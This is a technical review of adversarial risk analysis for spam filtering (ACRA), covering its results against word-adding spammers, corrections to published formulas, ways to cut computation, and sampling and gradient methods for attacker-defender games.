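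An early R package by Naveiro supports this reading. The function in *R/ranprob.R* (2019) draws the probability of being blocked "as seen by the adversary" from a beta distribution with mean r. Another, *Get matrix of probabilities of classifier believing that the emails is labeled*, computes r for every possible message with a five-word vocabulary. The package is a prototype, separate from the code released with the experiment, and its function *Email Attacker* adds words at random instead of looking for the best one. The package shows how Naveiro understood the spammer's belief, but it doesn't establish how the published attacks were made.

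If the spammer uses r, he is not the strongest opponent for either filter. In an invented example, a spam message contains three of the filter's words, each of which appears in a quarter of spam. Naive Bayes gives it a 95% probability of being spam. The spammer can add a rare word, found in 0.5% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, or a common one, found in 5% of spam and 40% of legitimate mail.

| Version of the message | Naive Bayes probability of spam | r |
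|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| With the rare word | 0.46 | 0.994 |
| With the common word | 0.60 | 0.978 |

The rare word would get the message past naive Bayes at a threshold of 0.5. But it hardly changes r, because a word that almost never occurs in spam counts as a probable disguise when r is calculated. A spammer who relies on r adds the common word instead, and naive Bayes blocks the message. The experiment may therefore understate the damage a spammer could do by targeting naive Bayes directly.

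A spammer who really knew the filter's rule would look for the cheapest version that passes. No such spammer attacked ACRA in this experiment.

In *Attacks Probability Distribution*, the prototype gives each of its 1,000 simulated spammers one set of utilities for all his options, whereas the published routine mistakenly draws new utilities for every attack. But the prototype uses the same utilities whether or not the spammer adds a word, so the cost of adding a word drops out, and he leaves the message alone only if no altered version looks safer to him. The default variance is also close to the largest that any probability can have, which makes the spammer nearly certain one way or the other about each version. The published experiment rules out such beliefs. Someone rebuilding the method from this code should restore the cost of adding a word.

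### What the three filters got wrong

The results below are for the 0-1 utility with k = 0.1. The last two columns give the rates as message counts for a test set of 1,150 messages with the usual share of spam.

| | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, clean mail | 88.6% | 6.8% | 19.0% | 47 | 86 |
| Naive Bayes, attacked mail | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50.0% | 47 | 227 |
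| ACRA, attacked mail | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% | 13 | 80 |

The paper and the thesis both give the false positive rate of naive Bayes as 0.680, which must be a misprint for 0.068. A filter that blocked 68% of legitimate mail and missed 19% of spam would be right about 51% of the time, but the published accuracy on mail the spammer hasn't altered is 88.6%. The plots of the same results also stop at 0.08.

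When the spammer adds one word, the false negative rate of naive Bayes varies widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for ACRA. A likely reason is that naive Bayes estimates the weight of a word that is rare in spam from a handful of training messages, so a different split can change how much the word helps the spammer.

Under the 0-1 utility, average utility equals accuracy. The other settings matter more to a mail provider because they penalise blocking legitimate mail. At a penalty of −10, naive Bayes has an average utility of roughly 0.1 to 0.4 per message on attacked mail in the plots, while ACRA and naive Bayes on clean mail both lie roughly between 0.5 and 0.8. Under all four settings, ACRA has higher accuracy and utility than naive Bayes does on clean mail. As the penalty rises, both filters block less legitimate mail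 but miss more spam.

### Why results get worse as k grows

The setting k controls how much the simulated spammers' beliefs differ from r. At r = 0.6, the standard deviation of the belief is 0.03 when k is 0.01 and 0.25 when k is 0.9. As k rises, both of ACRA's error rates go up and its accuracy falls, but accuracy stays above 90% across the range.

To see why, suppose one word would lower r to 0.5 and another, at the same cost, would lower it only to 0.6. The spammer in the test always prefers the first. ACRA's simulated spammers prefer the second in about 0.5% of draws when k is 0.01, 20% when k is 0.1, and 40% when k is 0.9. With more than 40 words to choose from, the forecast spreads out even further.

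The filter then gives too little weight to the attack the spammer uses, so more of his disguised messages get through. It gives the rest of the weight to words he doesn't add, which makes it more likely to flag legitimate messages containing those words.

Naveiro and colleagues conclude that the classifier protects herself better the more she knows about her opponent. This is surely right, but k measures how confident she is, and confidence helps only if her forecast is good. Her forecast is very good here because ACRA centres its distribution on exactly the value the spammer believes, so the best k is close to zero by construction. A mail provider who set k at 0.01 would be claiming to know what spammers believe to within a few percentage points. Naveiro and colleagues separately tested what happens when the spammer's beliefs differ from r, and in that case a larger k can work better.

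### Better than on clean mail

ACRA does better on attacked mail than naive Bayes does on unaltered mail. It makes 40 fewer mistakes on the test set of 1,150 messages, and 34 of those 40 are legitimate messages that it no longer blocks. This is surprising because an attack would normally make classification harder, and one might at best hope to undo the damage.

Naveiro and colleagues attribute this to the spammer altering nearly all his spam. That makes π_0 small, so ACRA gives little weight to a legitimate message's resemblance to ordinary spam. Dalvi and colleagues' filter blocked fewer legitimate messages for the same reason.

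The attack also helps the classifier directly. The spammer alters only spam, and does so predictably, so an added word is evidence that a message is spam. This benefit can outweigh the harm from the attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones contain the same suspicious words. Before any attack, another 5 legitimate messages and no spam contain those words plus "george". On this clean mail, naive Bayes blocks the messages without "george" and accepts those with it, so its only mistakes are the 20 legitimate messages it blocks.

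| Share of the 100 spam messages that get "george" | Naive Bayes on clean mail | ACRA with the correct forecast | ACRA with a forecast of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 mistakes | 20 | 105 |
| 50% | 20 | 25 | 55 |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| All | 20 | 5 | 5 |

When the spammer adds "george" to 90% of his spam, only 10 spam messages still look like the 20 legitimate ones. ACRA therefore accepts the version without "george", blocks the version with it, and makes 15 mistakes in all. If he adds the word to only half his spam, spam outnumbers legitimate mail in both versions, and ACRA makes more mistakes than naive Bayes did on clean mail, even with a perfect forecast. In this example, the attack helps the classifier only when the spammer alters more than 85% of his messages.

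The last column is more worrying. If the forecast is 90% and nobody attacks, ACRA lets through all 100 spam messages that naive Bayes would have caught. The example exaggerates the danger, because it contains only borderline messages. Blatant spam messages are so much more common among spam than among legitimate mail that ACRA would still catch them with a small π_0. But ACRA gained its advantage on borderline messages, so a wrong forecast would also do the most harm there.

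It therefore matters whether the spammer in the experiment attacks almost every time. Naveiro and colleagues don't report how many messages he altered, but his utilities give some idea. If he thinks a message will pass with probability s, he adds a word only if that raises the probability to at least 1.28s + 0.002. He leaves a message alone if he already gives it more than a 78% chance. He also gives up on a message with a chance of 1 in 10,000, unless one word can raise that about twentyfold. Between these extremes, almost any useful word is worth adding. Because r overstates the probability of spam, he also overestimates the chance that the filter will block a message, and he probably alters some messages that would have passed unchanged. These needless additions may explain why ACRA misses slightly less spam than naive Bayes does on clean mail.

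Naveiro and colleagues also compare the effect to regularisation, which keeps a model from relying too heavily on patterns in its training data so that it does better on new data. They cite Goodfellow and co-authors, who argued in 2015 that allowing for an adversary can improve a model's original accuracy. The comparison is less convincing for ACRA, which keeps the word probabilities of naive Bayes and changes only how the filter combines them. A regulariser should also help when nobody attacks, but the published results don't include a test of ACRA on clean data. The bank example suggests that ACRA could do worse than naive Bayes without an attack, since forecasting an attack that never came cost the bank more than ignoring the fraudster.

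ACRA could also be compared with naive Bayes retrained on labelled mail from after the attack. That filter could learn that spam now tends to contain "george" without modelling the spammer. If it matched ACRA, the gain over clean mail would come from the attack being predictable, and ACRA's own contribution would be providing a defence before any attacked mail had been labelled. That would still be very useful to a mail provider facing a new attack.

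## Reducing the cost of classifying each instance

ACRA is far slower than naive Bayes because it runs a simulation for every possible original of every message. Naveiro Flores gives the cost of classifying one instance x' as

K × |O(x')| × G

where K is the number of simulated attackers, |O(x')| is the number of possible originals, and G is the cost of finding one simulated attacker's best attack. G also grows with the number of attacks available, because the published routine evaluates every one of them.

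If a spammer could add and remove words freely, there would be 2^n possible manipulations for a filter that checks n words, or about 18 quadrillion for 54 words. If he can only add words, and at most k of them, the number grows roughly as n^k. The exact count is lower because the order of the added words doesn't matter. For 54 words and k = 3, n^k is 157,464, but there are only 26,290 ways to add at most three words.

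The next table shows the work needed to classify a received message that contains ten of the 54 words, with 1,000 simulated spammers for each possible original. The last column assumes a computer that evaluates a million attacks a second.

| Most words he can add (k) | Ways to add them to an empty message | Possible originals of the ten-word message | Attacks to evaluate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
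| 1 | 55 | 11 | 505,000 | 0.5 seconds |
| 2 | 1,486 | 56 | 60 million | 1 minute |
| 3 | 26,290 | 176 | 3.0 billion | 50 minutes |

Allowing a second word multiplies the work by about 120, and allowing a third multiplies it by another 50, because each extra word increases both the number of originals and the number of attacks on each one.

### Restricting the attacks

The simplest remedy is to rule out attacks that the spammer is unlikely to use. Naveiro and colleagues suggest limiting how many words he can insert, or assuming he cannot touch certain words. Suppose he can add at most two words. If he can choose them from only 20 of the 54 words, and the ten-word message contains four of those 20, the message has 11 possible originals instead of 56, and the number of attacks to evaluate falls from 60 million to 1.8 million.

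Leaving words off the list can make the classifier miss disguises that use them. If it leaves off "george", a spammer with access to a stolen mailbox could still find out that the word helps. ACRA would then do worse than naive Bayes against him, because it would miss this disguise and still give less weight to the message's resemblance to ordinary spam.

Naveiro and colleagues also mention limiting insertions indirectly, by subtracting a penalty from the spammer's utility for each added word. This has little effect on the size of the problem. If the spammer gains 5 when his message gets through and loses 5 when it is caught, a penalty of 0.5 per word strictly rules out only attacks that add more than 20 words, because their total penalty exceeds the difference of 10 between the two outcomes.

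Storing results requires only memory. Naveiro and colleagues propose keeping each originating set after computing it. The classifier could also keep the simulation results, because one simulation for an original x estimates the probability of every attack on x. She can then reuse these estimates if x is also a possible original of a later message.

### Sampling the possible originals

ACRA blocks a message when S(x'), the sum over its possible originals, exceeds the threshold t. The classifier can estimate this sum from a sample. In the plainest version, she draws N messages x_1, …, x_N from the clean distribution of spam and calculates

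I = (1/N) Σ_n p_C(x_n → x' | x_n, +) × 1[x_n is in O(x')]

where the last factor is 1 for a possible original and 0 for any other message. The trouble is that almost every draw is wasted. If one spam message in a million is a possible original of x', a sample of 1,000 will contain none 99.9% of the time. The estimate is then zero, and the filter accepts the message.

Importance sampling avoids this by drawing from a more useful distribution and correcting for the change. Naveiro and colleagues draw only from the originating set, in proportion to how common each original is among clean spam:

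p̃(x | +) = p_C(x | +) / Q, where Q = Σ_{x in O(x')} p_C(x | +)

The estimate becomes

Ĩ = (Q/N) Σ_n p_C(x_n → x' | x_n, +)

Suppose a message contains "george", which appears in 1% of spam, and two other words that each appear in a quarter of spam. Under naive Bayes, the version without "george" is 99 times as common among spam as the message itself, and each version without one of the other words is three times as common. Q is therefore 106 times the clean spam probability of the message, and 93% of draws will be the version without "george". The classifier should draw this original most often because it can contribute most to the sum.

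This method needs K × N simulated attackers however many originals there are. Naveiro Flores says this eliminates the dependence on the size of the originating set, but Q is still a sum over the whole set. For one-word attacks, the sum adds little computation, because working out how common an original is takes a single multiplication, while simulating the attack on it takes about 45,000 evaluations. The sum becomes an obstacle when the set is too large to list.

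Naive Bayes offers a way round the obstacle. If the spammer can add any number of words, the possible originals are all the messages that lack every word missing from x'. Their total probability is

Q = the product of (1 − θ_w) over the words missing from x'

where θ_w is again the share of spam that contains w. To draw an original, the classifier goes through the words in x' and keeps each one with probability θ_w. She never has to list the set. A limit of k added words requires more arithmetic, but still no list. Other generative classifiers may not allow this shortcut.

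Q can also settle some cases without simulation. Attack probabilities cannot exceed 1, so S(x') cannot exceed Q, and the classifier should accept the message whenever Q is at or below t. This happens exactly when r, the shortcut for the spammer's belief, is at or below the classifier's threshold f/(f + m), which is one half under the 0-1 utility. The simulation needs r anyway, so this check adds almost no computation.

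### Stopping early

The classifier doesn't always need the whole sample. After m draws she has an estimate Ĩ_m and a measure of its uncertainty, Δ̃_m. Naveiro and colleagues stop and declare the message malicious as soon as

Ĩ_m − 2Δ̃_m > t

The filter has no matching rule for stopping early on innocent messages, so it works through the full sample before accepting any message. Full ACRA blocks about 386 of the 1,150 messages in a test set, so roughly two thirds cannot benefit from early stopping. Stopping when Ĩ_m + 2Δ̃_m falls below t would extend the saving to them.

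The printed formulas need two corrections. The paper and the thesis both update the estimate after each draw with

Ĩ_m = [(m − 1) Ĩ_{m−1} + p_m] / m

where p_m is the attack probability for the m-th draw. The new term should be Q p_m. Without Q, the estimate is on the wrong scale, and the accompanying formula for Δ̃_m² can give a negative number, so anyone who copies the formulas into a program will probably notice.

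The other mistake is easier to miss. Naveiro and colleagues describe the following as the standard deviation of the estimate:

Δ̃ = √{ [Σ_n Q² p_n² − N Ĩ²] / (N − 1) }

Δ̃ is the standard deviation of a single term Q p_n. The estimate averages N terms, so its standard deviation is Δ̃/√N. The margin as printed doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

Suppose half the draws have an attack probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. Then S(x') is 0.5Q, and a single term has a standard deviation of 0.3Q. If t is 0.3Q, the filter should block the message. But in a large sample the printed rule compares t with 0.5Q − 0.6Q, which is negative, so even with more draws the rule would not block the message. With the standard deviation of the mean, which is the correct one, 16 evenly divided draws give a lower limit of about 0.35Q, which is enough to block it.

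The printed rule can also stop too soon. If the first two draws both have a probability of 0.8, which happens a quarter of the time, the measured standard deviation is zero and the estimate is 0.8Q. If t is 0.6Q, the filter then blocks a message it should accept. Dividing the standard deviation by √N doesn't solve this, because the result is still zero. The classifier should make a minimum number of draws before the first check.

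When the sample runs out, she should compare Ĩ itself with t. Requiring a margin at that point would penalize false alarms twice, because her utilities already penalize them.

For small originating sets, she can do without sampling. She takes the originals in order, starting with the most common. After each simulation, she knows that S(x') lies between the sum so far and that sum plus the total clean probability of the originals she has not reached. In the "george" example, with all quantities expressed as multiples of the message's own clean spam probability, the first simulation contributes 49.5 if half the spammers would add "george", and the other originals can add at most 7. She can then immediately block the message if t is below 49.5 or accept it if t is above 56.5. This decision is exact apart from the error in the simulated attack probability.

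### Cheaper attack probabilities

The remaining computation goes into estimating each attack probability. The classifier can reduce it by lowering K, the number of simulated attackers, but the simulation may then miss rare attacks. If a spammer leaves a blatant message unaltered with probability 0.002, a simulation of 100 spammers will include no such case 82% of the time. The classifier will then estimate the probability as zero and may let the message through, as it did under common knowledge, when it was certain of the attack.

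To avoid zeros, Naveiro and colleagues suggest adding one imaginary spammer to the count for every available attack:

p̂_C(x → x' | x, +) = (number of simulated attackers who turn x into x' + 1) / (K + |A(x)|)

This is the average that results from a Dirichlet prior (a probability distribution over sets of probabilities) that favours no attack over another. How much it distorts the forecast depends on the number of attacks relative to K.

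| K | Attacks available | Estimate for an attack nobody chooses | Estimate for an attack everybody chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 0.001 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 45 | 0.007 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 1,036 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

The last row covers two-word attacks on a nine-word message. In that row, the imaginary spammers outnumber the simulated ones by ten to one, and the forecast is close to uniform.

Small errors can matter too, because ACRA multiplies them by weights that can be large. A word that appears in 0.1% of spam has a weight of 999 in the formula for the odds. If no spammer would add the word, but the smoothed estimate of that probability is 0.007, the word alone makes the odds of spam about seven times as high as under naive Bayes. The filter could then block a legitimate message that contains it. Spreading a single imaginary spammer over all the attacks would still prevent zeros and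 would distort the forecast much less.

The classifier could also vary K, simulating more attackers for the originals that could still change the classification. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* applies a similar idea to a military allocation problem and finds the best option in 44 hours, compared with 43 days for an exact solution.

Naveiro and colleagues also propose a regression metamodel, a statistical model that stands in for the simulation. The classifier carefully estimates the attack probability for a limited number of pairs (x, x'), fits a regression to these estimates and uses its predictions from then on. Most of the computation then takes place before any message arrives.

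Choosing the inputs for this regression is hard, because the appeal of one attack depends on the alternatives. A spammer may add "thesis" to a message that already contains "meeting", but prefer to add "meeting" if it is missing. The inputs should therefore show how x' compares with the best other option. The predictions should also lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each original, which an ordinary regression doesn't guarantee. Simulating with a small K produces random errors, but a poor regression errs in the same direction for a word in every similar message, so a spammer could learn to exploit the mistake. The published experiments keep K at 1,000 and test neither the smoothing nor the regression.

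A better model of the spammer's beliefs would also save work. If his errors apply equally to every version of a message, all simulated spammers agree on the best single word, the best pair, and so on. The classifier can find these best choices once for each original message, so each simulated spammer has only k + 1 options to compare instead of dozens or thousands. If she adds smaller errors for particular words, as she probably should, she can keep a short list of nearly best choices.

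### Parallel computing

The simulations for different originals are independent, so different processors can run them in parallel. Naveiro and colleagues tried this on a 16-core processor, with a sample half the size of the originating set and no early stopping. The mean speed-up was 4.9 and the median was 4.5.

The paper doesn't specify whether the baseline for this speedup was full ACRA or the half sample on one core. If it was full ACRA, halving the sample accounts for a factor of about two, and the 16 cores contributed a factor of only about 2.4.

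Either way, the speedup is well below 16-fold, probably because there were too few originals to occupy all 16 cores. A message with ten of the filter's words has 11 possible originals, so a half sample contains five or six draws and leaves at least ten cores idle. Naveiro and colleagues also propose dividing the simulated attackers for each original among the cores, which would use all of them. Early stopping is less suited to parallel work, since a central process has to collect the results and some cores will process draws that turn out to be unnecessary.

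A mail provider with a queue of messages can more easily give each core its own message and classify close to 16 times as many messages an hour. Splitting the work on a single instance across cores makes sense mainly when somebody is waiting for the answer, as with a card payment.

### Accuracy and speed with smaller samples

Naveiro and colleagues tested sampling with early stopping on Spambase, using the one-word attack, the 0-1 utility and k = 0.1 for the spread of the spammer's beliefs. The sample size is expressed as a fraction of the originating set, and speed-ups are relative to full ACRA's time per message.

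| Filter, on attacked mail | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Median speed-up | Mean speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ACRA | 0.919 | 1.9% | 17.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Sample of 0.75 | 0.912 | 3.2% | 17.4% | 1.31 | 4.86 |
| Sample of 0.50 | 0.905 | 2.7% | 19.9% | 2.00 | 5.30 |
| Sample of 0.25 | 0.885 | 2.1% | 26.0% | 3.69 | 6.20 |
| Sample of 0.10 | 0.841 | 1.6% | 37.0% | not reported | not reported |
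| Naive Bayes | 0.761 | 6.8% | 50.0% | – | – |

The false positive rate for naive Bayes is again corrected to 0.068 from 0.680, which is a misprint. Spam makes up 39.4% of the messages, so a rate of 0.068 gives an accuracy of 1 − (0.394 × 0.500 + 0.606 × 0.068) = 0.762, close to the published 0.761, while 0.680 would give 0.391. Another version of the paper reports the rate as 0.0677.

Sampling half the possible originals keeps accuracy above 90%, and sampling a quarter matches naive Bayes on clean mail. Even sampling a tenth beats naive Bayes on attacked mail by eight percentage points, although for a message with 11 possible originals that means one draw, or two at most. This is less surprising because a single original often has most of the sampling weight.

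Most of the loss comes from missed spam. In a test set of 1,150 messages, full ACRA misses about 80 spam messages, and the filter with the smallest sample misses about 168. A margin that is too wide would have this effect, because the filter accepts every message that doesn't clear the margin. The false positive rate rises and then falls, which also fits the stopping rule. Each check is another chance to cross the threshold by luck, and a filter that draws fewer originals makes fewer checks. These explanations are tentative because the paper doesn't establish which version of the formula the experiment used.

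The median speed-ups are close to 1.33, 2 and 4, which the sample sizes alone would produce. The filter accepts the typical message, so early stopping saves no time on it. The means are higher because the filter blocks some messages after a few draws.

The mean speedup overstates the total saving, however. With the half sample, the mean would be 5.3 if two thirds of the messages were classified twice as fast and one third 12 times as fast. If all messages took equally long under full ACRA, the total time would fall to 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/12, or 36% of what it was, making the filter about 2.8 times faster overall. Naveiro and colleagues report only ratios, so we can't tell whether either version would be fast enough for a large mail provider.

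### Two added words

Naveiro and colleagues then let the spammer add at most two words, and tested the half-sample version of ACRA on Spambase, Ling-Spam and Enron-Spam. Enron-Spam is based on the email of employees at the failed energy company Enron.

| Collection | Filter | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | Naive Bayes, clean mail | 0.887 | 6.6% | 18.7% |
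| | Naive Bayes, attacked mail | 0.724 | 6.6% | 60.1% |
| | ACRA, attacked mail | 0.904 | 3.7% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | Naive Bayes, clean mail | 0.721 | 28.3% | 26.8% |
| | Naive Bayes, attacked mail | 0.534 | 28.3% | 100% |
| | ACRA, attacked mail | 0.824 | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | Naive Bayes, clean mail | 0.957 | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| | Naive Bayes, attacked mail | 0.800 | 4.0% | 100% |
| | ACRA, attacked mail | 0.958 | 3.9% | 5.7% |

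A spammer can get every spam message past naive Bayes on Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam by adding two words. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer also got every message through on Ling-Spam, but could add up to 20 words. In all three collections, ACRA restores or improves on the accuracy that naive Bayes had on clean mail. On Spambase, its accuracy is almost the same as it was with the half sample under one-word attacks.

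Naive Bayes is a weak baseline on Enron-Spam, where the gain looks largest. The published rates imply that about a quarter of the messages are spam, so a filter that accepted everything would be right about 75% of the time, more often than naive Bayes is on unattacked mail. ACRA beats that figure, mainly because it blocks fewer than half as many legitimate messages as naive Bayes. It misses slightly more spam than naive Bayes did before the attack.

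Naveiro and colleagues conclude that their improvements make it possible to solve large problems and use ACRA in operational settings. The results support this for one or two added words, but not much beyond that. Multiplying the best mean speed-up in the tests, 6.2, by the 4.9 from parallel computing gives a speed-up of about 30, but going from two added words to three requires about 50 times as much computation for the ten-word message. A fixed sample size would stop the number of simulations from growing with the originating set, but each simulated spammer would still have to compare some 15,000 attacks unless the classifier narrowed them down first. For images, which have far more features than these emails, Gallego and colleagues move the computation from classification to training.

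## Solving both decision problems together

When the attacker can see the classifier's rule, the classifier needs a separate forecast of the attack for every rule she might choose. Suppose the bank in the worked example blocks high and medium payments at random, choosing a whole-number percentage of each to block. It has 101 × 101 = 10,201 rules to compare. With 1,000 simulated fraudsters for each rule and three options for each fraudster, it must evaluate about 31 million options, which is manageable. But a spam filter that gives each of 54 words one of ten weights has 10^54 possible rules, which is too many to compare this way.

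Uncertain outcomes add more computation, because each option must then be averaged over many simulated outcomes. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* counts the calculations needed for a military commander who divides her forces among several battlefields in steps of 10%, knowing that her opponent will see the division and respond. An exact solution takes just over a million calculations with two battlefields and 10 quadrillion with five.

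Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games*, give the number of random draws that plain Monte Carlo simulation needs when the defender moves first and the attacker responds:

|D| × [J × (|A| × Q + 2) + 2P]

Here |D| and |A| are the numbers of defences and attacks, J is the number of simulated attackers for each defence, Q is the number of outcomes simulated for each attack, and P is the number simulated for the defender's own utility. If the decisions are continuous, the analyst must replace them with a grid. If each side has a one-dimensional grid, halving the spacing of both roughly quadruples the computation.

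### Finding the best decision by sampling

Bielza and co-authors proposed augmented probability simulation (APS) in 1999 for a single decision maker, and Ekin and colleagues extended it to games. The method treats the decision d as if it were random, like the outcome θ, and gives the two a joint distribution proportional to utility times probability:

π(d, θ) ∝ u(d, θ) p(θ | d)

Summing this distribution over the outcomes gives each decision a probability proportional to its expected utility. The best decision is therefore the mode, the one that appears most often in a large sample.

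Utilities must be positive for this to work, so the analyst may need to add a constant. In the bank example, adding 21 gives utilities of 1 for a missed fraud, 20 for a false alarm and 21 for a correct decision. The table uses the forecast that the fraudster changes two thirds of his high payments.

| The bank's rule | Expected utility | Share of the sample | Share after raising to the power 1,000 |
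|---|---|---|---|
| Block H | 20.644 | 33.23% | 0.3% |
| Block H and M | 20.764 | 33.42% | 89.2% |
| Block M | 20.720 | 33.35% | 10.5% |

Adding the constant doesn't change which rule is best, but it makes the shares almost equal. The bank would need about five million independent draws to tell the best two rules apart with reasonable confidence. Raising the expected utilities to a high power H solves this problem by increasing the best rule's share relative to the others.

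The analyst usually can't sample from π directly, so she uses a Markov chain, a sequence of draws in which each depends only on the one before:

1. Starting from the current decision d and outcome θ, propose another decision d̃. A move must be as likely as its reverse.
2. Simulate an outcome θ̃ of the proposed decision.
3. Move to the new pair with probability min{1, u(d̃, θ̃)/u(d, θ)}. Otherwise stay, and count the current decision again.
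4. After many repetitions, discard the early draws and choose the most frequent decision.

Step 3 uses only the utilities because step 2 already produces each outcome with the right probability. If the current payment has utility 21 and the proposed rule misses a fraud, the chain moves with probability 1/21.

To sharpen the peak, the analyst simulates H outcomes in step 2 and multiplies their H utility ratios in step 3. This makes each iteration slower and can leave the chain stuck. Even under the bank's best rule, 86% of batches of 1,000 payments contain at least one missed fraud, and each missed fraud makes the chain about 21 times less likely to accept the batch. Ekin and colleagues therefore increase H gradually in their harder examples.

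### One chain inside another

In a game, the outcome also depends on the attack. Each time the outer chain proposes a defence, the program draws one set of utilities and beliefs for the attacker. It then runs an inner chain over his possible attacks and their outcomes, and takes the mode as his choice. It simulates what that attack does to the defender, then accepts or rejects the proposed defence. Because the program draws new utilities and beliefs for each proposal, the outer chain averages over the defender's uncertainty about the attacker.

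With N outer steps and M inner steps, this takes N × (2M + 5) + 2M + 4 draws. Neither |D| nor |A| appears in the formula, but a chain needs more steps to find the peak among 15,000 attacks than among 15. Ekin and colleagues' conclusion that the amount of computation doesn't depend on |D| or |A| is therefore too strong. The formula also assumes H = 1. With a larger H, each proposal needs H simulated attackers, each with his own inner chain.

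Naveiro Flores compares APS with plain Monte Carlo on a game in which each side decides what share of its resources to spend on defending or attacking a server. Both sides' utilities are known. The number of samples increases until 90% of repeated runs find the best decision.

| Grid spacing | Method | Outer samples | Inner samples | Outer H | Inner H | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
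| 0.1 | Monte Carlo | 1,000 | 100 | – | – | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | APS | 60 | 100 | 900 | 20 | 0.240 |
| 0.01 | Monte Carlo | 717,000 | 100 | – | – | 13.479 |
| 0.01 | APS | 300 | 100 | 6,000 | 100 | 2.461 |

APS is 34 times slower than Monte Carlo on the coarse grid but five times faster on the fine one. Monte Carlo's running time grows about 1,900-fold between the two grids, not 200-fold as the thesis says, while APS's grows tenfold. The sample sizes are not directly comparable, because Monte Carlo draws an outer sample for every defence and APS simulates H outcomes at every step. On the fine grid, Monte Carlo simulates 72 million outcomes for the defender and APS simulates 1.8 million.

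Most of Monte Carlo's difficulty arises because expected utility is nearly flat around the best decision. The number of defences rises ninefold, from 11 to 101, but the sample for each rises 717-fold because neighbouring defences are hard to tell apart. A defender who mistakenly picks a neighbour of the best defence loses almost nothing, so she may not need this precision. The published Monte Carlo routine also draws new outcomes for every defence. Reusing the same random numbers across defences is a standard way to compare close options with fewer draws, and it might narrow the gap.

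### Deterring a denial-of-service attack

Naveiro Flores also applies APS to an organisation whose only competitor may flood its website with traffic to win its customers. The organisation can buy protection against 0 to 195 gigabits per second (gbps) in steps of 5, and the competitor can attack on 0 to 30 days. The strength of an attack follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 5 gbps, which gives the probabilities in the second column below.

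| Protection (gbps) | Chance that one day's attack gets through | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30 days of attacks |
| 5 | 44% | Nearly the same |
| 10 | 3% | A mixture of long and short campaigns |
| 15 | 0.1% | No attack |

The best choice is 15 gbps, the cheapest plan that deters the competitor. Larger plans have almost the same expected utility, so the first sample showed no clear peak, and one appeared only after H was raised to 8,500. The thesis's value for the whole market, €3 million, is the one to use when rebuilding the example, because the paper's €30 million doesn't fit its statement that half the market is worth €1.5 million.

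With 40 plans and 31 possible attack lengths, this problem is small enough for plain Monte Carlo. The analysis also estimates the attack probabilities for each plan before running the defender's chain, so it still goes through the plans one by one. The example is therefore better evidence that APS can handle flat utilities than that it can handle very large sets of decisions.

A smaller example in the same work shows how uncertainty about the attacker can change the decision. An organisation chooses a protection level from 0 to 9. Each extra level costs €50,000, and a successful attack destroys the €7 million business. If the organisation knows the hacker's utilities and beliefs exactly, it should choose level 8, which is just enough to deter him. If it is uncertain about them, ARA recommends level 9. At level 8 the hacker has a 5% chance of success, and he attacks if his liking for risk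 is above about 1.15 on the model's scale. The organisation considers every value from 0 to 2 equally likely, so the chance of an attack is about 42%. Moving to level 9 costs another €50,000 and almost eliminates that chance.

### Gradient methods

When decisions consist of many continuous numbers, such as the weights of a model, the defender can improve hers in small steps. At each step she works out the gradient, which shows how her utility changes with each number, and moves in the direction that raises it fastest. The complication is that the attacker's best response changes too. If α is her decision and β*(α) his response, the full derivative of her utility is

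∂u_D/∂α + (∂u_D/∂β) × (dβ*/dα)

The second term accounts for the attacker's reaction. Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, test their methods on a game in which the defender chooses a number α and the attacker chooses a number β, with utilities u_D = −7α − β² and u_A = −3(β − α)². The attacker's best response is β = α, so the defender's utility becomes −7α − α², which is highest at α = −3.5. A defender who treated β as fixed would see a slope of −7 everywhere and keep lowering α forever.

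Most games have no formula for β*, so the program finds it with gradient steps for the attacker. In the example, each step moves the attacker 60% of the remaining way to α. The estimate of dβ*/dα is therefore 0.6 after one step, 0.84 after two, and close to its true value of 1 after ten. Stopping after two steps would lead the defender to choose −4.96. Naveiro and Ríos Insua use 40 steps.

They give two ways to calculate the derivative. The forward scheme updates dβ/dα alongside each of the attacker's T steps. The backward scheme stores all T steps, then works back from the last one, calculating how a small change at each step would have affected the defender's final utility. If one evaluation of the utilities takes time τ and the attack consists of m numbers, they say the backward scheme takes time on the order of Tτ and the forward scheme on the order of mTτ. The backward scheme must store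 T versions of the attack, while they say the forward scheme stores only one. In tests with up to 500 numbers for each side, the forward scheme's time grew in proportion to that number, while the backward scheme's stayed about the same.

Both figures for the forward scheme need correcting. The scheme also has to store dβ/dα, which has m × n entries if the defender chooses n numbers, so it saves memory only when n is smaller than about T. But it can be much faster than the published version, which calculates all m × m second derivatives of the attacker's utility. The scheme needs only the product of the matrix of these derivatives with each of the n columns of dβ/dα, so the time can fall to the order of nTτ.

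The convergence conditions also contain a sign error. As printed, they require the attacker's utility to increase as he moves away from his best response, but gradient ascent requires the opposite. The copying game violates the printed condition.

### Predicting the quality of wine

Naveiro and Ríos Insua tried the backward scheme on a public collection of 4,898 white wines, each with 11 measurements and a quality score from 0 to 10. In their story, a producer trains a regression model to predict the scores, and a rival alters the measurements to bring the predictions down to zero. He minimises

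c × (predicted score)² + the sum of squared changes to the measurements

for each wine, where c expresses how much he cares about the score. The producer chooses the model's weights knowing that he will see them. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary ridge regression, which keeps its weights small but ignores the rival. Its error grew with c, while that of the model that allowed for him stayed almost constant.

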